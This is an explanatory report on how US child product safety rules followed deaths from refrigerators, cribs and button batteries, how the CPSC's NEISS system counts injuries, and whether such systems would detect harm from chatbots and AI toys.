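# Regulating consumer AI products before or after harm: lessons from child product safety

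## What incident-driven and anticipatory regulation mean

Consumer product safety regulation consists of the laws, standards and enforcement powers governments use to try to keep household goods from injuring their users. It covers cribs, toys, cigarette lighters, lawn mowers and thousands of other products. In the United States, lawmakers and agencies wrote most of the safety rules for children's products after children had died or been injured. Chatbots and talking toys are now entering homes, which raises the question of whether governments will address harm from consumer AI only after people have died.

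Incident-driven regulation means rules that lawmakers or agencies adopt in response to injuries or deaths. Anticipatory regulation means rules that require testing, approval, limits or a pause before anyone has recorded injuries. An incident here is an event in which someone is harmed in connection with a product, whether or not anyone has shown that the product caused the harm.

### A scale from lawsuit to sales ban

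Incident-driven and anticipatory regulation are the ends of a scale, and most real measures fall somewhere along it. A lawsuit for damages is at the incident-driven end because it cannot begin until a product has hurt someone. The prospect of paying damages may still make other manufacturers more careful.

A recall can come a little earlier, because it reaches units that have not yet hurt anyone. The seller stops distributing the product and offers owners a repair, replacement or refund. Many recalls still start from injuries. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 305 recall announcements in the United States in 2024 and connected the recalled products to 869 injuries, up from 549 in 2023, and 15 deaths. It is hard to say how many of these people a faster recall would have spared, and the group raises the question without answering it. Companies can also recall a product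 because of what it contains. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a Congressional Research Service legal overview last updated in 2018, cites a count of 20 million toys recalled in 2007, mostly over lead paint.

Safety standards apply to every future unit of a type of product, whoever makes it. A standards body can write one before anyone is injured, but it usually starts from a known hazard. Products are then tested against the standards before they are sold. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires nearly all children's products to be tested by a laboratory the CPSC accepts, and the manufacturer or importer must issue a written certificate. This testing is anticipatory for the individual product but much less so for the hazard, because the laboratory tests against existing rules, many of which came out of earlier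 accidents. A product can therefore pass even if it poses a danger that no rule covers yet.

Approval goes further by shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2014), an audit for Congress, explained that a consumer product may generally stay on the US market unless there is sufficient evidence that it is unsafe. Where a regulator must approve a product before it is sold, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, the manufacturer must show with reasonable certainty that the product will not harm consumers. Most of the industry and consumer representatives GAO interviewed did not want the CPSC to put that burden on consumer goods in general. CPSC officials called approval for every product unrealistic but thought it could be acceptable for a single product line, such as cribs.

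How anticipatory a sales ban is depends on when it comes. The full ban on lawn darts, which players throw at a target on the grass, came late. The Food and Drug Administration banned them as toys in 1970 but exempted darts marketed only to adults. Toy stores kept selling them, people kept dying, and the CPSC banned all sales in 1988. The government acted earlier on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. In 1998 the CPSC asked manufacturers to remove certain phthalates from rattles and teething rings because a study had left the health effects uncertain. In 2008 Congress banned some of them from children's toys while an expert panel studied the issue, and the panel reported in 2014.

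California's recent measures fall toward the anticipatory end in form. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reported that a new state law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys to children under 16. This resembles the phthalate ban more than the lawn dart ban because it takes a whole class of product off sale for a time. Limits on use are milder because they keep the product available and change only how it is used. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 include limits on chatbot sessions.

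### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The CPSC is the federal agency responsible for the safety of most household products, and its design explains much of why American product safety leans toward incident-driven regulation. In the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), the U.S. Congress found that too many products on the market presented "unreasonable risks of injury", that users often could not anticipate those risks, and that state and local control was inadequate. It set up the CPSC to protect the public against such risks, help consumers compare the safety of products, develop uniform standards, and promote research into the causes of injuries.

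The Act covers "unreasonable" risks, so it does not aim to prevent every accident. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hammer, which is not defective just because a bad swing could break a finger. CPSC staff weigh a product's usefulness, the severity of the possible harm, who is likely to suffer it, and whether users can see the danger or a label can reduce it.

The Commission has broad legal powers but uses the stronger ones sparingly. It investigates deaths and injuries, collects data on them and tests products. It can issue mandatory standards, and ban a product where no feasible standard would protect the public. Companies must report serious hazards to it. It can also inspect factories and warehouses, order a recall after a hearing, and seek civil and criminal penalties. But the law generally makes it defer to industry's voluntary standards where those work and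 companies follow them, and it negotiates most recalls with the company concerned.

Manufacturers do not need the CPSC's approval before they sell, import or distribute a product. Some products need testing and certification, as described above, but the agency's main task begins once goods are in people's homes. GAO noted that Congress set the agency up to respond to risks after products reach the market, so this timing does not reflect a failure of its staff to look ahead. The agency oversees about 10,000 types of product, and in September 2014 it had 528 full-time staff, 41 percent fewer than in 1975.

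The agency also lost its quorum in 2025, and two commissioners voted to hand virtually all its authority to the chairman. No court had yet addressed whether that was legal when Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* appeared. The CPSC announced in *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) that two new members had restored the quorum on September 8, 2026. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) joined a large coalition in opposing budget proposals for fiscal year 2027 that would move the CPSC's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services and cut its staff by 14 percent, to 459.

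### Five steps from hazard to rule

The process of turning a hazard into a rule that companies obey has five steps: detection, reporting, investigation, standard-setting and enforcement. Their order can vary, and a case can skip one, but delay can arise at each.

Detection means noticing a signal, a pattern in the data that suggests a hazard and justifies investigation. At the CPSC, a team of statisticians reviews incident reports every day for signals. The available data limit how quickly the team can find them. GAO found that death certificates, one of the agency's sources, could be two or more years old, and that some records contained little information about the product.

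Reporting is how information moves between companies, the CPSC and the public. A company must tell the CPSC "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is a substantial hazard. Information reaches the public more slowly, because the CPSC must usually give a manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to comment before naming it publicly, and the manufacturer can go to court to block the disclosure.

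In an investigation, staff work out whether the hazard is real and how bad it is. They sort hazards into three classes, the highest for those likely to cause death or grievous injury. Some questions are easy to settle, such as whether a toy contains lead, but others need toxicologists or epidemiologists, and the CPSC has few of them. In a later report, also called *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), GAO concluded that the agency still needed to improve its processes for addressing product defect cases.

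Standard-setting has produced some of the longest delays. The mandatory rule for cigarette lighters took about ten years. In 1994, the CPSC began working with window blind makers on cords that can strangle children. The first voluntary standard followed in 1996 and the industry revised it at least six times, but in September 2014 still no standard dealt with the remaining danger. Some manufacturers objected that cordless blinds would cost too much. Consumer groups replied that the technology already existed, and in 2011 a coalition of them walked out of the process.

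Robert Adler, then a CPSC commissioner, blamed the cost-benefit procedures that Congress imposed in 1981 for slowing the agency's rulemaking. By his count, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the agency wrote 24 safety rules between 1973 and 1981 and ten in the next 34 years. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the procedures, because a new agency might deal with the most obvious hazards first and Congress also told it in 1981 to defer to voluntary standards. Still, the drop is very large, and CPSC staff told GAO that they could issue rules for infant products more quickly when Congress let them use a simpler procedure.

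A death can lead to a rule for some products while a related rule stalls. Reese Hamsmith, aged 18 months, died in December 2020 after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Congress passed Reese's Law in 2022, and the CPSC issued a mandatory standard for products containing button batteries in 2023. Reese's mother also pushed for a separate toy regulation. CBS News reported in *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* that the toy regulation had not moved forward, at a time when the CPSC had lost leaders and staff.

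Enforcement is quick only when a company cooperates. In 2009 CPSC staff began to learn of young children swallowing small, very strong magnets sold for people aged 13 and over. Two of these magnets can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and make holes in it. The agency persuaded some retailers to stop selling them in 2010 and issued a public alert in 2011. By July 2012 recall talks with one manufacturer had failed, and the staff filed a formal complaint, only the second for any product in 11 years. The parties settled in May 2014, about five years after the first reports. The CPSC can seek emergency action in federal court when a product presents an imminent danger, but its officials could remember only one attempt, over lawn darts in 1986, which failed.

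In these cases, most of the delay came after the agency knew about the hazard, so better injury data alone would not have shortened it much. With consumer AI, more of the delay may come before an agency knows about the hazard, because of the nature of the products.

### How consumer AI products differ from a crib

A consumer AI product is a product or service that people use for personal purposes and whose main function depends on an AI model. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and carries out tasks on almost any subject. A companion chatbot converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with its user over many sessions. An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. These categories overlap, since someone who confides in a general chatbot every night is using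 it as a companion.

The AI toy is the easiest of these to fit into existing law. The 1972 Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that people use in a home, a school or recreation. A toy is clearly an article, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot on a website is one, because the definition does not mention software.

A crib stays the same after it passes a laboratory test, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot or an AI toy overnight, and the product may then behave differently without anyone in the house touching it. Manufacturers of children's products must have a product tested again after a material change. That is manageable for a new paint or hinge, but if a developer adjusts a model every few weeks, somebody has to decide which adjustments are material. Updates also let the developer correct a fault in every copy at once, while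 a recalled crib stays dangerous in any home where the owner has not heard about the recall.

The harm may also be psychological. When a crib traps a child, a doctor can see the injury and the parents know which product was involved. Emotional dependence or worsening depression can build up over months of conversation and may never bring anyone to an emergency department, where the CPSC gets much of its injury data. These conditions also have many other causes, so an investigator needs the base rate, which is how often they occur in a population whether or not people use the product. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers such harm, because it defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness" and does not mention psychological harm that falls outside these categories.

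Finally, a chatbot can reach millions of users within weeks. Physical goods pass through factories, ports and shops, where inspectors have some chance to examine them, but software does not. With so many users, any delay in dealing with a hazard allows more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard harms one user in 100,000 each year. A crib model in 50,000 homes would produce one case every two years, while a chatbot with 50 million users would produce 500 cases a year, or 2,500 over the five years that the magnet case took. But 500 cases a year should also be far easier to notice, provided that someone records them and knows how many people use the product.

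## How children's deaths led to safety rules

Refrigerators, cribs and button batteries killed children for years before federal rules required manufacturers to change the products. The length of the delay depends on whether one counts from the first known death or from the death that made the hazard famous, which can come much later.

### Refrigerators

Before the late 1950s, household refrigerators typically had latches that opened only from the outside, according to UL Standards & Engagement, a standards organization. A child who climbed in while playing and shut the door was trapped in an almost airtight box. The first death is hard to date, but lawmakers must have known of the danger by 1951, when California made it illegal to discard a refrigerator where children could reach it. Two years later the state required owners to remove the door or the latch before discarding one. These measures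 worked only if every owner remembered them. In *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985), Kraus called such measures "active" and contrasted them with "passive" ones, which change the product so that nobody has to do anything.

Congress wanted a passive measure, so it first asked manufacturers to fit releases inside refrigerator doors and then turned to legislation. A Senate subcommittee took up two bills in April 1954 (U.S. Senate, *Safety devices on household refrigerators*, 1954), and a House subcommittee held hearings on another in July 1955. President Eisenhower signed the Refrigerator Safety Act on August 2, 1956. No single child's death stands out in this history. The National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, published that October, acknowledges that other accidents killed many more children, but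 says that "the appalling spectacle of even a small number of helpless children suffocating" had aroused widespread interest.

The Act called for a standard for the inside release, but nobody knew how hard a trapped toddler could push. In late 1955 the Bureau had tested about 60 children aged two to five in a box that looked like a "Santa Claus chimney", rewarding them for pushing on the door as hard as they could. A significant proportion could not push with more than 10 pounds of force, and a latch that opens that easily is difficult to build. In the summer of 1956 researchers ran a more realistic experiment on 201 children, using a playhouse with the inside dimensions of a refrigerator. A Disney cartoon on the inside wall lured each child in. The door then closed, leaving the child in the dark for up to three minutes while observers recorded how the child coped with one of several release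 devices. The manufacturers' trade association paid for most of the study.

The rule required refrigerators made from October 30, 1958 onward to have a door that a child could open from the inside by pushing it or turning a knob. According to Kraus, the standard set the necessary push at 15 pounds, which was too much for a significant share of the children in the experiment. The design change still seems to have worked. Kraus found that none of the refrigerator entrapments in California between 1972 and 1981 involved a unit built after the Act took effect.

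Children kept dying in older refrigerators because the rule covered only new ones, and a refrigerator of that period lasted about 15 years. A newspaper editorial, *Death by Refrigeration*, reported that 1962, four years after the rule, had been the worst year on record. A later CPSC warning cited 96 deaths since 1973.

### Cribs

Danny Keysar died in a Playskool Travel-Lite, a portable crib with mesh sides and hinges in its top rails that let it fold flat. If the rails gave way with a child inside, they formed a V that could close on the child's neck. The earliest Travel-Lite death listed in Kids In Danger's *The Horrific Legacy of the Playskool Travel-Lite Portable Crib* happened on July 4, 1991, before Danny's. Two more children had died in Travel-Lites by January 1993. The general danger may be older, since Kraus cites a 1979 medical report of an infant strangled in a mesh portable crib,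 though not necessarily in the same way.

The first remedy was a recall, and it mostly failed. Zivan reconstructed it largely from court records in *Playskool Travel-Lite Crib (Part B)*. The manufacturer, Kolcraft, had sold 11,600 of the cribs, and they had been off the shelves for almost a year when the CPSC wrote to the company in February 1993. The cribs came without registration cards, so Kolcraft had no list of owners. Its first notice to shops was a letter-size black-and-white poster, and CPSC staff complained that the pictured crib did not carry the Playskool name. Kolcraft later agreed to notify about 26,000 pediatricians. A fourth child died in July 1995. By June 1996 only 2,736 cribs were accounted for, returns had stopped, and the CPSC closed its case.

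On May 12, 1998, a Travel-Lite crib collapsed at a Chicago day care home and strangled 16-month-old Danny. State child welfare workers had inspected and approved the home eight days earlier, according to the reporter Felcher, a friend of the family. A sixth child died in the same model three months later. Other companies had sold cribs with similar rails, more than 1.5 million in all between 1990 and 1997. Kids In Danger's *Danny's Story* reports at least 19 deaths.

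Danny's parents, Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar, founded Kids In Danger and campaigned for ten years before Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008. By then, the lead-paint recalls of 2007 had made the safety of children's products a national issue. The part of the Act named after Danny closely addresses what went wrong in his case. It requires mandatory standards for durable infant products, independent testing, and product registration so that manufacturers can reach owners in a recall (Consumer Federation of America, 2010). The Act also covered cribs already in use, so day care homes could no longer keep old ones that failed the current standard.

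Danny Lineweaver was one of several children whose cases led to the reform. He became entangled on a crib's corner post, and his family had long sought the provision on older cribs (Consumer Federation of America, 2018). Another boy, Liam, died in a crib with a faulty drop side. One company had built the crib and another had sold it under its own name, and the resulting confusion delayed the CPSC's investigation until more children had died.

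Drop-side cribs, introduced in the 1940s, have one side that slides down so that a parent can easily lift the baby out. The design could leave gaps that trapped infants. Kids In Danger, citing CPSC figures, reports that at least 32 have suffocated or been strangled since 1997. One mother, whose son Tyler died in 1997, had bought the crib new and knew that it met CPSC standards, but the federal crib rule dated from 1973 and covered such things as slat spacing. Kraus found no significant fall in crib strangulations in California after that rule, although the CPSC had claimed a 40 percent reduction in injuries and deaths. Old cribs stayed in use, and some new ones had other hazards.

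The 2008 Act required the CPSC to revisit crib safety. Evidence against existing designs was plentiful by then. Global Health NOW's *Drop-down Crib* gives 3,520 incidents and injuries for 2007 to 2010. A new standard, effective June 28, 2011, banned drop-side cribs and set tougher tests for crib hardware and slats. The rule for the type of crib that killed Danny followed in June 2012, according to the law firm Romanucci & Blandin's *Congress Announces Stricter Safety Rules 14 Years After Infant's Death*.

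### Button batteries

A swallowed button battery can burn through a child's throat in as little as two hours. CPSC's *Making Families Safer from Button Cell or Coin Battery Dangers* reports 27 deaths and an estimated 54,300 injuries treated in emergency rooms from 2011 through 2021. A commissioner's statement, CPSC (2023), put total deaths at more than 70 children. It also dated the 27 deaths to 2016 through 2021, so the agency's figures do not quite agree. Whichever dates are right, dozens of children had almost certainly died before Reese Hamsmith died in December 2020.

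The mandatory toy standard already limited children's access to batteries, but the battery Reese swallowed came from a remote control, which the standard did not cover. Ordinary household goods had only a voluntary standard, UL 4200A, which manufacturers could ignore, even though a toddler can reach a remote control about as easily as a toy.

Reese's mother, Trista Hamsmith, founded Reese's Purpose to warn parents and press for a law, as Kids In Danger's *Reese's Story* describes. President Biden signed Reese's Law on August 16, 2022, 20 months after Reese died. The CPSC proposed a rule in February 2023 and in September made the latest edition of the safety standard UL 4200A mandatory. Products that contain button cell or coin batteries must now pass tests showing that young children cannot get the batteries out, and must carry warnings. The requirements apply to general household products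 made or imported from October 23, 2023, according to CPSC's *Button Cell and Coin Battery FAQs*, although the agency delayed enforcement until March 2024. Warnings on battery packaging became mandatory in September 2024. Toys that meet the toy standard are exempt.

### Two ways of measuring the delay

The counts in the table end on the date each rule took effect, except the count for folding cribs, which ends in June 2012, when the rule was announced.

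| Hazard | First known death | Death that gave the law its name | Rule | Delay from first known death | Delay from the named death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator latches | 1951 or earlier (inferred from California's law) | None | October 1958 | At least 7 years | Not applicable |
| Folding portable cribs | July 1991 | Danny Keysar, May 1998 | June 2012 | 21 years | 14 years |
| Drop-side cribs | 1997 or earlier | Danny Keysar, in a different type of crib | June 2011 | At least 13 years | 13 years |
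| Button batteries | 2011 or earlier | Reese Hamsmith, December 2020 | October 2023 | At least 12 years | Just under 3 years |

The delay is shorter when counted from the death of the child a law is named after than from the first death, mainly because laws tend to take their names from later victims. Danny was the fifth child to die in a Travel-Lite and the twelfth on Kids In Danger's list for all cribs of the type. A law gets a child's name after a campaign has begun, so counting from that child's death measures how long the campaign and the rulemaking took, while counting from the first death also includes the years before anyone connected the deaths. That can take many years because each death may look like an isolated accident to the family, the police and the coroner.

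Counting from the first death also has a weakness, because the result depends on how broadly one defines the hazard. If the hazard is folding top rails, the delay is 21 years. If it is any mesh portable crib that can strangle an infant, the delay is at least 33 years, based on the 1979 report. Neither figure fairly measures how slow the regulator was, since an agency may learn very little from a first death. A better measure of that would start when the agency knew of a pattern. The CPSC had three reports of deaths in Travel-Lites by February 1993, which makes the delay about 19 years.

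The time between a named child's death and the resulting safety rule ranged from under three years to 14 years. Danny's parents first needed a law to make the CPSC write standards for infant products, and then had to wait while the agency worked through those products one at a time. Reese's Law covered a single hazard, and the CPSC could adopt an existing voluntary standard once it was strong enough. The rule came 13 months after the law. If the existing standard is the main reason for the difference, technical work done before a famous death can save years afterward.

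### Why one death can move a legislature

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly puts a problem on the policy agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined such an event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Oil spills and earthquakes fit this definition well. Birkland also stressed that a focusing event has more effect when organized groups are ready to use it.

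The death of one child in a crib does not fit the definition very well, because it happens in private and people outside the town may never hear of it. Parents have to turn it into a public event, which can take years. Ginzel (2012) was still doing so at the Capitol 14 years after her son Danny died. She told the audience that four other babies had died in that model of crib before him. Hearing this from his mother can move people more than reading it in a table of deaths.

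Legislators have long understood that individual deaths can persuade people more than statistics do. The Texas Observer (1963) reported that a Texas legislator named Eckhardt brought the widows of dead workers to a hearing on safety bills and defended the practice by saying that "this is a matter of flesh and blood and bones and not just statistics". Individual cases also persuade for a less sentimental reason. People who hear of 27 deaths in 11 years, in a country of more than 300 million, can correctly reply that the risk is very small. When they hear of a single death, they ask whether somebody could have prevented it, and somebody plainly could have when a child died in a crib that the government had recalled five years earlier.

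A law written around one death may fit other cases badly. In 2003, a folded cafeteria table fell on a six-year-old in Ohio and killed him. The state responded with Jarod's Law, which set up wide-ranging school inspections, but repealed it a few years later after schools complained of the expense. Congress reduced this risk with refrigerators because the Bureau tested children's strength before the standard was settled. Statistics and experiments are probably most useful for deciding what a rule should require.

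The standard American example of a tragedy leading to a law is the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, and used diethylene glycol, a poison, to dissolve it. The law at the time did not require anyone to test a drug for toxicity before selling it. According to Wax (*Elixirs, diluents*, 1995), 105 patients died, and Congress passed the Act in reaction.

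Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), question this simple story, which they call the tragedy narrative. In it, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond. This leaves out the earlier efforts to pass the law. Congressional committees held hearings on food and drug bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935, before the poisonings of September and October 1937. The publisher of *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the Act, describes a five-year struggle between interest groups. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* recounts that officials had already assembled an exhibit of dangerous products, which a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors", and that women's groups were campaigning for the bill. It also says that the drug crisis pushed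 the bill into law.

A bill and a coalition already existed when the poisonings happened. The poisonings still mattered, because the bill might otherwise have passed later or in a weaker form, but Congress would have had much less to pass if there had been no bill. The children's cases look similar. Refrigerator bills had been before Congress for two years when the Act passed, Danny's parents had spent nearly a decade on reform when the lead-paint recalls came, and a button-battery standard existed before the CPSC had to write a rule. A death seems to affect when a law passes more than what is in it, although three or four cases are too few to be confident.

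### Do safety rules take 50 years?

Lisa LeVasseur of the nonprofit Internet Safety Labs wrote in *In Defense of Cyber Product Safety for Civilians (or Something)* (2024) that US product safety laws usually emerge around 50 years after a new commercial product launches. LeVasseur gave the example of seat belts, which became mandatory in cars in 1968, sixty years after the Model T went on sale. *Digital Product Safety* (2025), a set of slides by LeVasseur, repeats the 50-year figure, but neither source provides a dataset for it. A later abstract by LeVasseur adds that scientific understanding of a product's long-term risks typically takes 50 to 70 years. It dates the mass production of digital products from 1983, which would put regulation of them in the 2030s.

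This clock starts at mass sale, so it should usually give longer delays than a count from the first death. The cases here give very different answers:

- Drop-side cribs fit the claim or exceed it, with 60 to 70 years between their introduction in the 1940s and the ban of 2011. But the first federal crib rule came in 1973, after about 30 years.
- Electric refrigerators sold widely from 1927, which makes the delay to the 1958 rule about 31 years.
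- Folding portable cribs with the dangerous rails went on sale in about 1990 and came under a mandatory standard in 2012, 22 years later.
- Thin plastic bags came into use at dry cleaners in the late 1950s. Kraus records that California required a suffocation warning on them from July 1959, within a few years at most.

The range runs from a few years to about 70, so 50 years is not a reliable rule. LeVasseur could reply that a printed warning hardly counts as safety regulation. That objection has some merit, because Kraus found that infants were still suffocating on plastic sheeting in cribs, at a rate of about 30 to 50 a year nationally. But anyone who counts only strong rules has to define "strong" in advance, or the 50-year figure can be made to fit almost any product. The starting date is just as flexible. A chatbot is more than 40 years into its history if we count from the start of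 digital products in 1983, but only a few years in if we treat it as a product of its own. California's new limits roughly fit the 50-year figure by the first count and are remarkably early by the second. LeVasseur is still right that safety rules can take several decades to arrive.

A larger problem is that LeVasseur's examples and the three histories all involve hazards that became famous, usually because they killed people. If a designer notices a danger before a product goes on sale, or an early rule removes it, there are no victims to make the hazard famous. The phthalate restrictions are a partial exception, though it is hard to say how much harm they prevented. Case histories therefore exaggerate how often rules come late, and we cannot tell from them by how much. A proper test would select products at the time they went on sale and follow all of them, including those that never hurt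 anyone.

Some hazards are missing from this history because children died but no general law followed. Kraus counted 84 children who suffocated in refrigerators or freezers in California between 1960 and 1981, and about 110 who died when tunnels or trenches in earth or sand collapsed on them. California had no statewide law on such collapses. Many communities required barriers around construction sites, but most of the children killed in collapses died in places like beaches and vacant lots, where there was no manufacturer to regulate or product to redesign.

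## How agencies count injuries from products

An agency can notice a pattern like the Travel-Lite deaths only if somebody records each case and brings the records together. This work, called injury surveillance, is the continuous collection and analysis of injury data to find hazards. The CPSC does most of it through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a sample of hospital emergency departments that it has used since 1972 to estimate how many injuries nationwide involve consumer products.

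### From the emergency department to the database

CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) gives an example of an 80-year-old woman who caught her foot on an extension cord while vacuuming, fell, and hit her head on the wall and the kitchen floor. When a patient like her arrives, a nurse or doctor asks how the injury happened and writes the answer in the medical record. Every later step in counting the injury depends on this note, which clinicians write mainly to treat the patient.

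A NEISS coordinator then goes through all the department's records for the day and picks out the cases that fit the agency's rules. The hospital can use its own staff or outside coders for this job. According to CPSC's *Coding Options*, the agency pays for the work, trains each coder for one or two days, and wants the data within five days of the visit. Once a year, a representative reviews some of the records again to check their quality.

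The rules mainly cover unintentional injuries that happen outside work and involve a consumer product or a recreational activity. The product does not have to be at fault. The coordinator looks up each product in an alphabetical list and enters its code, which is 0115 for a vacuum cleaner. The codes can be quite specific. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of lawn mowers, which have separate codes for walk-behind and riding models. If no code seems to fit, the coordinator can temporarily enter 9999, and CPSC staff decide whether to add a new code. The form has room for three products, so in the woman's case the coordinator would have to choose among the vacuum cleaner, the cord, the wall and the floor.

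The coordinator also enters the patient's age, the diagnosis, the injured body part and where the injury happened, and writes a narrative of up to 400 characters. The narrative starts with the patient's age and sex, describes what happened, and ends with the clinician's diagnosis. It should include the brand name if the record has one. Software checks the entries as the coordinator types and rejects impossible ones, such as a concussion of the foot.

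CPSC analysts start screening the cases for new hazards on the day the data arrive. When they want to know more about a case, an investigator interviews the patient or a relative by telephone or in person. The interview can reveal the brand and sometimes yields a sample of the product for laboratory testing. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025) reports about 450,000 product cases a year. Staff select only about 7,000 of them for investigation, reach 1,025 people and complete 750 investigations, or one for every 600 cases.

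### From a few cases to a national estimate

The hospitals form a probability sample, which means that every eligible hospital had a known chance of selection. The CPSC divided a 2020 list of 4,723 hospitals into five groups, one for children's hospitals and four based on the number of emergency visits, and drew a separate sample from each group. It chose 43 of the 2,984 small hospitals, so each chosen hospital represents about 69 hospitals, and each injury recorded there counts as about 69 injuries. This number is the case's weight, and the national estimate for a product is the sum of the weights of all the cases that involve it.

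Suppose, for illustration, that the sampled hospitals record 12 injuries from a new toy in one year:

| Hospital group | Hospitals on the list | Hospitals in the sample | Weight per case | Cases (invented) | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 4 | 32.5 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 5 | 347.0 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 0 | 0 |
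| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 3 | 78.0 |
| Total | 4,723 | 100 | | 12 | 457.5 |

The estimate is about 460 injuries, and the five cases from small hospitals account for three-quarters of it. If one of those five children had gone to a children's hospital instead, the estimate would have been about 13 percent lower.

In practice the CPSC adjusts the weights every month, using the formula

weight = (N / n) × (n′ / r) × R

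Here N is the number of hospitals in the group, n is the number the agency selected, n′ is the number of those still eligible, and r is the number that reported that month. R corrects for changes in the total number of emergency visits since the agency drew the sample. If only 33 of the 43 small hospitals reported, and nothing else changed, the weight of a case from a small hospital would rise from 69 to about 90. Missing hospitals are a problem in practice, since the CPSC says that only 77 of the 100 reported in 2024.

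Because NEISS is a sample, every estimate has a margin of error. The CPSC expresses it as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × CV × the estimate. For toys in 2023, the CPSC recorded 6,099 cases and estimated 184,621 injuries with a CV of 0.12. The interval is wide for a category as large as all toys, running from about 142,000 to 227,000 injuries.

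The CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is below 1,200 injuries, is based on fewer than 20 cases, or has a coefficient of variation above 33 percent. Its public website does not show estimates that fail any of these tests. The estimate for the toy in the example fails the first two. With twice as many cases, it would pass the second test but still fail the first, because the estimate would be about 915 injuries.

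These thresholds apply to published estimates. An analyst can still look into a single worrying case, but only if it is in the sample. Overall, NEISS records about one in 33 of the product injuries that emergency departments treat. A hazard that sent ten children a year to emergency departments would appear about once every three years, or more often if many of them went to children's hospitals, where the sample is denser. Sampling at the overall rate would probably have missed all six known Travel-Lite deaths. NEISS measures common injuries well, but whether it catches a rare hazard early depends partly on chance.

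NEISS also does not record how many people use a product or for how many hours, so its counts alone do not give injury rates. Emergency departments treated an estimated 454,000 bicycle injuries and 386,000 basketball injuries in 2024, but these figures do not show which activity is more dangerous per hour.

### National totals, deaths and complaints

Schroeder (2026), in *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States*, estimated that emergency departments treated 15.1 million injuries related to consumer products in 2024. About 3 million of them involved stairs, ramps, landings or floors. The total for all medically treated injuries was 38.8 million, including people treated in doctors' offices or clinics and people admitted directly to a hospital. NEISS does not cover these people, so the CPSC estimates their number with a model that combines NEISS with other federal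 health surveys. More than half of the 38.8 million therefore comes from the model. Neither figure includes people who never sought treatment, and neither implies that the products caused the injuries.

Schroeder estimated that there were 59,900 deaths in 2023, the latest year with data. Falls accounted for 70 percent of them, mostly among older people, and just over 1,000 infants suffocated. To estimate the total, CPSC staff start from national death records, which sort deaths by cause. They pick out the causes likely to involve products the agency regulates and estimate what share of each to count, based on where the deaths happened. This method can show how many people died in falls, but not whether a particular model of ladder was involved.

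For deaths linked to products, the agency needs individual reports. It collects death certificates, which can arrive late and lack details about the product. It also receives reports from medical examiners and coroners, who investigate sudden and violent deaths. These reports may describe the scene in much more detail. Both sources cover only some of the deaths.

The public can also report directly to the CPSC through SaferProducts.gov, a website that Congress ordered in the 2008 Act and the agency opened in 2011. People can report injuries and also near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. NEISS does not capture near misses, since a parent who notices a loose crib rail in time has no reason to visit an emergency department. Reporting is voluntary, however, and most people who have an accident never file a report. News coverage of a product can also bring in many more reports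 even if the product has become no more dangerous. The reports therefore cannot be used to calculate a national total, and the CPSC does not guarantee that they are accurate.

The CPSC receives more than 525,000 cases a year from these and other sources, including news articles. Staff select about 4,000 for investigation and complete 2,950, or 74 percent. The rate for NEISS cases is 11 percent, probably because people who file complaints leave their contact details and want to talk. About four in five completed investigations begin outside NEISS. Companies must also report certain hazards, under different rules.

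### Would these systems notice harm from a chatbot?

Under the 2020 manual, coders at NEISS hospitals report a self-inflicted injury only if it involves a firearm, or if the patient is 12 or younger and the incident involves a consumer product. They would leave out a 15-year-old who harmed herself without a firearm after months of long conversations with a companion chatbot, even if the doctor's notes described the chatbot at length. The CPSC issued a new edition of the manual in 2025, which may differ in detail.

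If the patient were 11, the case could qualify, but probably because of the object she used to hurt herself. The manual defines a consumer product in much the same words as the 1972 Act, so it is doubtful that a chatbot counts. A coder could record the chatbot under 0557, the code for computers and electronic games, but a child hurt by a falling computer would get the same code, and someone would have to read the narratives to tell the two cases apart. The coder could also enter 9999, which would at least make CPSC staff consider whether chatbots need their own code.

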